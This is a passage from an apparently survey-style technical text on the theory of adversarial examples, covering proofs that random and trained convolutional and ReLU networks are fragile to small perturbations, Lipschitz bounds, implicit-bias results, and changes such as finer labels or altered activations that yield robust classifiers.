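In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)*, Daniely (2025) treats an input as $q$ positions with $c$ channels each (three for a color photograph), so $n = cq$. SO(d) is the group of rotations in $d$ dimensions, applied here to the $c$ channel values. Applying the same rotation at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights. If the weight distribution favors no direction, the rotated network is as likely as the original, so a fixed input in a random network behaves like a randomly rotated input in a fixed network.

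If every activation is also odd, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$, then reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Each label therefore covers half of the rotated inputs, unless the output is zero. By the isoperimetric inequality for rotations, nearly all rotated inputs lie close to one with the other label. As long as the first layer is convolutional and random, the later layers can have any width. There can also be any number of them, because a network with odd activations cannot give every input the same label. For ReLU, Daniely's result requires random convolutional layers throughout, constant depth and slightly more than $\ln n$ channels, and the distance grows by a logarithmic factor.

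The guaranteed distance depends on how varied the input is. If the vectors of channel values differ greatly across positions, it can be of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. If they all point in the same direction, it is of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{c}$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{q}$. With 512 channels at 49 positions and odd activations, the distance guaranteed with 95% probability lies between 7% and 48% of the input's length, while $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.6%. The guarantee is not useful with only a few channels. For four channels, the guaranteed distance is at least 3.8 times the input's length, but reversing the input's sign changes the answer and moves the input by only twice its length. The proof does not give a method for finding the perturbation.

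*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reduces the distance to order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ for inputs with few values near zero. It proves that one gradient step succeeds with probability at least 95%. However, the depth must be constant and the number of channels must not grow too much from layer to layer. The activation must also have a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

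The main difficulty in the proof is bounding how much a random convolution can stretch a vector. A Fourier transform splits the input into its spatial frequencies. The convolution acts on each frequency separately, so one huge matrix becomes many small ones, each with about as many dimensions as there are channels. Standard results on random matrices bound the stretching at each frequency. For the bound to hold at all frequencies at once, the number of channels must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. A photograph with 224 by 224 pixels has three channels and 50,176 positions, whose logarithm is 10.8, so the theorem covers it only if the unspecified constant is below 0.28.

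The table compares the results. A distance of 1 in these units is typical for a random linear classifier. "Constant" means that the distance does not grow with $n$ for a given success probability and depth.

| Result | Network | Main condition on width | Depth | Distance in units of ‖x‖/√n | Way to find the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Constant | Of order √(ln n) | Gradient flow or small steps |
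| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU or smooth | Less than exponential in n; for ReLU also more than n | One hidden layer | Constant | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | No layer exponentially wider than another | Constant | Constant | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, almost any activation | No upper limit | Constant | Constant | One gradient step |
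| Daniely | Convolutional, odd activation or ReLU | No upper limit | Any for odd activations, constant for ReLU | Up to √q, with an extra logarithmic factor for ReLU | None |
| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Convolutional, smooth | Limited growth in channels | Constant | Constant | One gradient step |

### Why a much smaller perturbation is rarely enough

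So far, the theorems give only an upper limit on the worst-case distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* calls the order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ essentially optimal because a random linear classifier rarely has a closer boundary. That argument alone doesn't rule out shorter attacks on networks with hidden layers. An attacker might find a direction in which the output changes much faster than the gradient at $x$ suggests.

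The Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is the largest value of $|f(x) - f(y)|/\|x - y\|_2$ over all pairs of inputs. A perturbation that changes the network's classification of $x$ has to change the output by at least $|f(x)|$, so its length is at least $|f(x)|$ divided by the Lipschitz constant.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, calculate this constant for fully connected networks with $L$ hidden layers of equal width and no biases. They scale the weights so that each hidden layer preserves the length of its input on average, which makes the output of order $\|x\|_2$. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant is then of order

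$$\sqrt{n\,(1 + \ln L)}.$$

The worst-case distance is therefore usually at least of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n(1 + \ln L)}$. For a fixed depth, this matches the upper limit up to a constant. The dependence on depth is weak, since going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies the formula by only 2.4. Earlier upper estimates that allowed deep networks of moderate width grew exponentially with depth. (The word "usually" is necessary because the output is sometimes close to zero by chance, and the boundary is then much closer.)

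The new estimate requires each layer to have at least on the order of $nL^6(1 + \ln L)$ neurons. For CIFAR-10 photographs and three hidden layers, that is about five million neurons per layer, times an unspecified constant. With random biases from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution, the upper estimate becomes $\sqrt{n}\,(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N})$, where $N$ is the width, and the guaranteed distance shrinks accordingly.

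In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of the bias-free networks is of order $n\sqrt{1 + \ln L}$. If typical pixel values are of order 1, an attacker has to change some pixel by at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant and the same weak dependence on depth. Attacking a random linear classifier requires changes of the same order.

The comparison with a random linear classifier fails in the $\ell_1$ norm, where the attacker's best strategy is to change only the most influential pixel. In the scaling used by Dirksen and colleagues, the largest entry of a random gradient with 3072 entries is about 4, but the Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt{n} \approx 55$. At some inputs, then, a single pixel has far more influence than any pixel has at a typical input. The Lipschitz constant therefore gives a much weaker lower bound in this norm than the linear approximation suggests.

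### Training, data and accuracy

A network with random weights has not been trained. Its average risk is exactly 50% on any two-class data, because reversing the signs of the final weights reverses every answer and gives an equally likely network. The theorems therefore concern whether a perturbation changes the answer, not whether the answer is correct. They apply to one input at a time, chosen independently of the weights. For any data distribution, most inputs are vulnerable in most random networks, but a given network may have some inputs that are not vulnerable.

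The proofs rely on the weights being independent of the data, and training removes that independence. The terms of the output also no longer cancel at random, because training pushes the output up for one class and down for the other. Near an input $x$, the worst-case distance is roughly $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, so it grows if training increases the size of the output by a larger factor than the gradient norm, and shrinks if the gradient norm increases by the larger factor.

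A linear classifier's worst-case distance can be larger or smaller than is typical for a random one. In Tanay and Griffin's task with half-black and half-white images, the trained classifier's distance was more than a third of the length of the longest possible image, compared with a typical 1% for a random linear classifier. For 4s against 5s and for airplanes against automobiles, the support vector machines' distances were nearly three times the random averages of 0.028 and 0.014. Boundary tilting can push the distance well below the random average.

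Daniely and Schacham are most interested in tasks that some classifier can solve robustly. Their theorem shows that random weights almost never give such a classifier, even when one exists, but it doesn't establish whether training finds one. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate even from odd digits and usually found adversarial examples within a few units of inputs with norm 28. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks in general remain nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

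## Trained networks: what is proved, what is measured and what does not follow

The theorems on random networks do not apply after training, because training makes the weights depend on the data. Proofs about trained networks need other assumptions, such as that training barely moves the weights or that the data have a simple structure. Under such assumptions, several theorems show that ordinary training produces a fragile network, in some cases although a robust network of the same kind exists. The cause of the fragility differs between theorems, which is relevant to an older dispute about why adversarial examples exist.

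### Weights that stay near their starting values

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the one-step attack on random networks to lazy training. The networks have one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons, and the inputs have length 1. Every neuron starts with standard normal weights, and training may move its weight vector by at most $C_0/\sqrt{h}$ for a constant $C_0$. Much of deep learning theory studies this regime because theorists can prove that training reaches a low error in it.

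A weight vector has length about $\sqrt{n}$, so moving it by at most $C_0/\sqrt{h}$ hardly changes the neuron. But the output is a sum over $h$ neurons divided by $\sqrt{h}$, so together they can shift it by up to $h \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{h}} \cdot \frac{C_0}{\sqrt{h}} = C_0$. Since a random network's output is of order 1, this is enough to learn the labels. The same movement changes the gradient with respect to the input by at most $C_0$. The gradient starts with length about $\sqrt{n/2}$, so it remains long, and a step of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ along it still changes the answer.

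The theorem covers every network in the regime, so it holds however the weights were trained. Even adversarial training can't help if the weights stay this close to their initial values. Wang and colleagues prove that the error rate under attack is at least 90% for any data on the unit sphere.

The theorem requires the width $h$ to lie between $n^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{n^{0.24}}$. For CIFAR-10 images ($n = 3072$), the lower limit is about 230 million neurons. If the constant is 1, the upper limit is below 1,000, so no width qualifies until the dimension reaches about three million. The experiments, which are more relevant to ordinary sizes, found that the accuracy of trained two-layer networks under attack dropped sharply at perturbations of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Accuracy under attack improved when the weights could move farther from their initial values, which suggests that some of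 this fragility comes from lazy training and may not apply to networks whose weights move a lot.

### Why training averages the clusters

The next group of theorems places no limit on how far the weights move but restricts the data. In the simplest version, the data form $k$ tight clusters whose centers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are mutually perpendicular and have length $\sqrt{n}$. Half the clusters belong to class +1 and half to class −1. Any two centers are $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, so a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest center withstands perturbations of length up to about $\sqrt{n/2}$, or 71% of the input's length.

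A linear classifier can also label all the clusters correctly. Its weights are $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $y_j$ is the label of cluster $j$, and its output at each center equals that cluster's label. But $w$ has length $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the boundary is only $\sqrt{n/k}$ from each center. With 100 clusters, this is 10% of the input's length. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the input slightly away from every center of its own class and slightly toward every center of the other class, because the small changes in output add up.

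Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer end up with the same weakness. They build on a known result about gradient flow. If gradient flow gets every training example right with a small enough loss, the direction of the weights approaches a stationary point of the following problem:

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

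where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. Stationary means that the usual first-order conditions for an optimum hold. For a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training point. For a network, small weights and a distant boundary are different goals.

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, a robust network can have a much larger parameter norm than a fragile one. The robust network can use one neuron per cluster, with weights $2\mu_j/n$ and a bias of −1 that keeps the neuron inactive on all the other clusters. After the best rescaling between the two layers, its value of $\frac12\|\theta\|_2^2$ is about 100, nearly all due to the biases. The fragile network needs only two neurons, one for the sum of the positive centers and one for the sum of the negative centers, and its value is 0.14. Both networks output the correct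 label at every center, but a preference for small norm strongly favors the fragile one.

This comparison gives only the intuition, because gradient flow may stop at a stationary point that isn't the minimum. Vardi and colleagues therefore prove that every stationary point is fragile. They use $N$ nearly perpendicular training points of length $\sqrt{n}$ in place of clusters. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, an attacker can change the network's answer at every training point with a perturbation of order $\sqrt{n/N}$ in the direction of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, subtracting it from points of class +1 and adding it to points of class −1.

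The direction depends only on the training data, so it works on all the training points and on every network that gradient flow could converge to, whatever the network's width. Universal perturbations of image networks behave similarly.

The theorem applies only when the training points are few or nearly perpendicular to each other. With $n = 3072$, it covers up to 1,024 exactly perpendicular points but only about eight random ones. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, the same perturbation changed almost all answers even when there were far more training points than dimensions.

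Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed this limit by requiring only the cluster centers to be nearly perpendicular. The training set can then be very large, and the result also covers new inputs. With at least about $k\ln^2 n$ training examples, the network at every stationary point classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{n/k}$ changes its answer for nearly all of them. Frei and colleagues also construct an accurate network that withstands perturbations of up to $\sqrt{n}/8$ on almost every input.

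The conditions still require very high dimensions. If the noise within a cluster has a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions. If the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the conditions allow nine clusters for images of CIFAR-10's size. The theorem therefore identifies a mechanism but doesn't establish how fragile a CIFAR-10 network must be.

It also describes training that continues forever. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyzed gradient descent over a finite time, starting from small weights and training only the hidden layer. They proved that each neuron's weight vector becomes a nearly even average of the cluster centers of one class. The whole layer therefore repeats the two-neuron picture from the calculation above, with the same fragility of order $\sqrt{n/k}$.

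### Two changes that make the network robust

If averaging is the problem, a network that learns each cluster separately should be robust. Li and colleagues train a network to predict the cluster rather than the class, then merge the clusters into the two original classes. The classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{n}$, the best possible order, without training on adversarial examples. They also report that finer labels made networks more robust in experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Outside such experiments, someone has to supply the finer labels, and it isn't obvious what the clusters of a natural class such as "dog" would be.

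Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the labels and change the activation. In their network, a neuron with weights $w$ outputs

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|_2^{\,p-1}},$$

which is ordinary ReLU for $p = 1$. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, raised to the power $p - 1$. A neuron that points to the average of many clusters forms a large angle with each of them, so its response becomes weak.

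Suppose class +1 has $K$ clusters with perpendicular centers of length 1, and the output should be 1 at each center. With one neuron per cluster, half the sum of squared weights is $K$. A single neuron pointing to the average of the centers has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each one, so the same quantity must be $K^{p/2}$. The single neuron therefore has the smaller sum when $p$ is below 2 and the larger sum when $p$ is above 2.

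The 2024 paper proved robustness only for networks built by hand and conjectured that training would find them. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the conjecture for $p > 2$. The comparison suggests the same range, but their proof follows the path of training instead. They showed that gradient flow on ordinary examples converges to a classifier that withstands perturbations of nearly $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$. No classifier does better, because at a radius of $\sqrt{2}/2$ an attacker can make any classifier fail on a share of inputs at least as large as the rarer class. The theorem assumes very tight clusters, equally many examples from each, small starting weights and a squared loss instead of the usual logistic loss.

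The illustration has 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. After training, a ReLU network of width 200 was fragile, as were a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier. With $p = 3$, the trained network was close to the best possible robustness. The data, labels and general training method were the same, so the difference came from which functions the network could learn easily.

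### Directions in which the data never vary

A network can also be fragile because training does not change some components of its weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that all the data lie in a subspace, so the inputs do not vary in the $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it. Gradient descent changes each hidden neuron's weights by a sum of multiples of training inputs, and this sum has no component in those $\ell$ directions. The weights therefore keep their random starting values in those directions.

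The surviving weights make the output sensitive to changes that never occur in the data. If half the neurons are active, the part of the gradient in the unused directions has length at least $\frac12\sqrt{\ell/n}$. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation of order $|f(x)|\sqrt{n/\ell}$ in these directions changes the predicted class. Such a perturbation moves the input away from all real examples of both classes, so it can't be a step toward the other class.

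Real images come close to this assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance, as do 153 of the 784 directions for handwritten digits. But the remaining 5% still affects the other weights during training. The theorem on perturbations is also far more restrictive than the one on gradients. For images of CIFAR-10's size, it applies only to networks with at most eight hidden neurons, even if nearly all directions are unused.

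Starting with smaller weights or adding a sufficiently large penalty on the squared weights is a simple way to reduce the leftover component and make the network more robust in the unused directions. Neither would solve the problem of averaged clusters, where the fragile directions are those that separate the classes.

### How far the training theorems reach

Gradient flow is an idealization, and practical training differs from it in at least two ways, one of which is the time it takes. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a case with two ReLU neurons and one training example per class, at −1 and 1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to it, but from almost every starting point the remaining error after $t$ steps shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, so halving the error requires squaring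 the number of steps.

They call this rate prohibitively slow and expect, without proof, that larger networks will be no faster. But a slow approach to the best boundary needn't leave the network fragile. Under their update rules, the boundary lies at about $C/\ln(\eta t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $C$ depends on the starting weights. If $C = 1$ and $\eta t$ is a million, the boundary is at 0.07 and the nearer example is 0.93 away, compared with an optimum of 1.

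The solution that training finds also depends on the optimizer. Gradient descent favors solutions with small weights in the Euclidean norm. *Watch Your Step* (2026) recounts that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, can favor a different solution that depends on the maximum norm of the weights, and that this preference depends on the learning-rate schedule. The theorems of Vardi and Frei therefore don't automatically apply to networks trained with Adam, which could be more or less robust.

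### Four explanations and the √n result

Researchers had offered several explanations of adversarial examples before any of these training theorems were proved. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed linearity, because small changes to many pixels add up in a weighted sum. Fawzi and colleagues blamed low flexibility, because a classifier that can detect only a small difference between the classes can't keep its boundary far from both. Tanay and Griffin replied that some linear classifiers are very robust, and blamed boundaries that tilt along directions in which the data vary little. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks use features that predict the label well, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity, boundary geometry and fragile features, along with large gradients and weight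 matrices that stretch some directions strongly.

The √n result supports one part of Goodfellow's account, since a linear classifier is enough to produce the large discrepancy between random noise and attacks. But the explanations differ on why the worst-case distance is short, and the √n result doesn't show which is right, because the ratio of the random distance to the worst-case distance is the same for every linear classifier, however short both distances are.

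In the cluster model, for example, one classifier can be three times as robust as another while both have a gap of order √n. With 20 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the averaging linear classifier has its boundary at 22% of the input's length, and its gap is 23.8 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The nearest-center classifier has its boundary at 71%. Noise can push an input toward any of ten opposing centers, which reduces this classifier's gap somewhat, but the gap is still at least about 18.

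We can use the same model to test the explanation that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough. The means of the two classes are $2\sqrt{n/k}$ apart, so the upper limit on robustness that Fawzi and colleagues proved for error-free linear classifiers is $\sqrt{n/k}$, and the averaging classifier reaches it. Their explanation is exactly right for linear classifiers on these data, but it fails for a ReLU network, which is flexible enough to be robust and still becomes fragile through training.

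The subspace theorem of Melamed and colleagues is close to Tanay and Griffin's tilting picture, with leftover random weights in place of overfitted ones. Tilting into unused directions does not explain the cluster model, because the harmful direction there is the difference between the class means, along which the data vary a great deal. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to explanations that rely on the low dimension of real data. It points out that Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples in 2019 that stay within the data's own surface, as Gilmer and colleagues had for spheres.

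That paper proposes another quantity, the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", which is roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to one class. It reports that this dimension correlates with robustness, unlike the dimension of the input space, which is fixed, or that of the data, which is low. The correlation does not establish whether a lower dimension causes robustness or merely accompanies it, but the quantity has the advantage that training can change it.

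The explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues overlaps with several of the others. Li and colleagues regard the averaged clusters as an example of a predictive but fragile feature. The low-noise pixel in the earlier two-pixel example is another, and the classifier that relied on it was also a case of boundary tilting. It therefore seems wrong to look for a single explanation. Deciding which ones apply to a given network requires examining the harmful directions, for instance how much the data vary along them and how well they predict the label.

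### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training can lengthen the worst-case distance, by about tenfold in the CIFAR-10 measurements of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. For the gap to stay the same, the tolerance for random noise would also have to grow about tenfold.

The evidence suggests that the gap can change. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues, errors were farther from the images than they would be if the boundary were flat, so the ratio of the noise length to the distance to those errors was below the linear value of 23.8. Their digit classifier is a more extreme case, because training on attacks made it less accurate in random noise.

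The flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues found after adversarial training suggest the opposite, a gap closer to that of a linear classifier. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because they measured curvature at the boundary points nearest to the images, while the effect of random noise, which is much larger, depends on the boundary's shape over a wider region.

We know precisely what adversarial training converges to only for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression under attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount, gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest margin under attack. An earlier proof needed a step size that shrinks exponentially with $\sqrt{n}$, which is about $10^{-24}$ for CIFAR-10 images if the hidden constant is 1. The new proof allows larger steps and also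 shows faster convergence. The larger margin does not change the Euclidean gap, because the classifier is still linear.

### Four inferences that fail

A network can be accurate in random noise without being robust to attacks. In the cluster model of Frei and colleagues, an input is a cluster center plus Gaussian noise that can be as long as the center itself. The trained network labels nearly all such inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{n/k}$ fools it on nearly all of them. If noise of a given length does change the answer, that noise is itself a successful perturbation, so the worst-case distance is at most that length. Accuracy in noise guarantees robustness to attacks only for a smoothed classifier.

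High dimension does not make fragility unavoidable, although that is another common conclusion. The robust networks constructed by Vardi, Frei, and Min and Vidal withstand perturbations that are a fixed fraction of the input's length in any sufficiently high dimension. High dimension even helps them, because it leaves room for many nearly perpendicular clusters. The trained ReLU network can be fooled by a perturbation whose size, relative to the input's length, is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, which depends on the number of clusters $k$ rather than on $n$.

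The role of high dimension is less settled for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it a "fundamental factor" in the emergence of adversarial examples, but leave open how it acts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that the concentration of measure in high dimensions probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It raises the alternative possibility that a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no algorithm of a certain restricted kind can find it efficiently.

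A gap of order √n doesn't prove that a network is linear, since the nearest-center classifier and some quadratic classifiers also have one. A stricter test would measure the gap at several flip probabilities $\varepsilon$. For a flat boundary in high dimensions, the gap should grow by a factor of 1.8 when $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.01 to 0.1, whatever the distance to the boundary. A network could still pass this test if its boundary curves strongly in a few directions, because random noise can miss them.

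Robustness may require some flexibility, as the images of vertical and horizontal lines show for linear classifiers, but a more flexible model isn't necessarily more robust. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for every width, so adding neurons doesn't make the trained network robust. In Min and Vidal's experiment, adding two layers didn't either. Changing the activation did, and so did using finer labels in Li and colleagues' work. Both changes altered which of the many accurate networks training produced.
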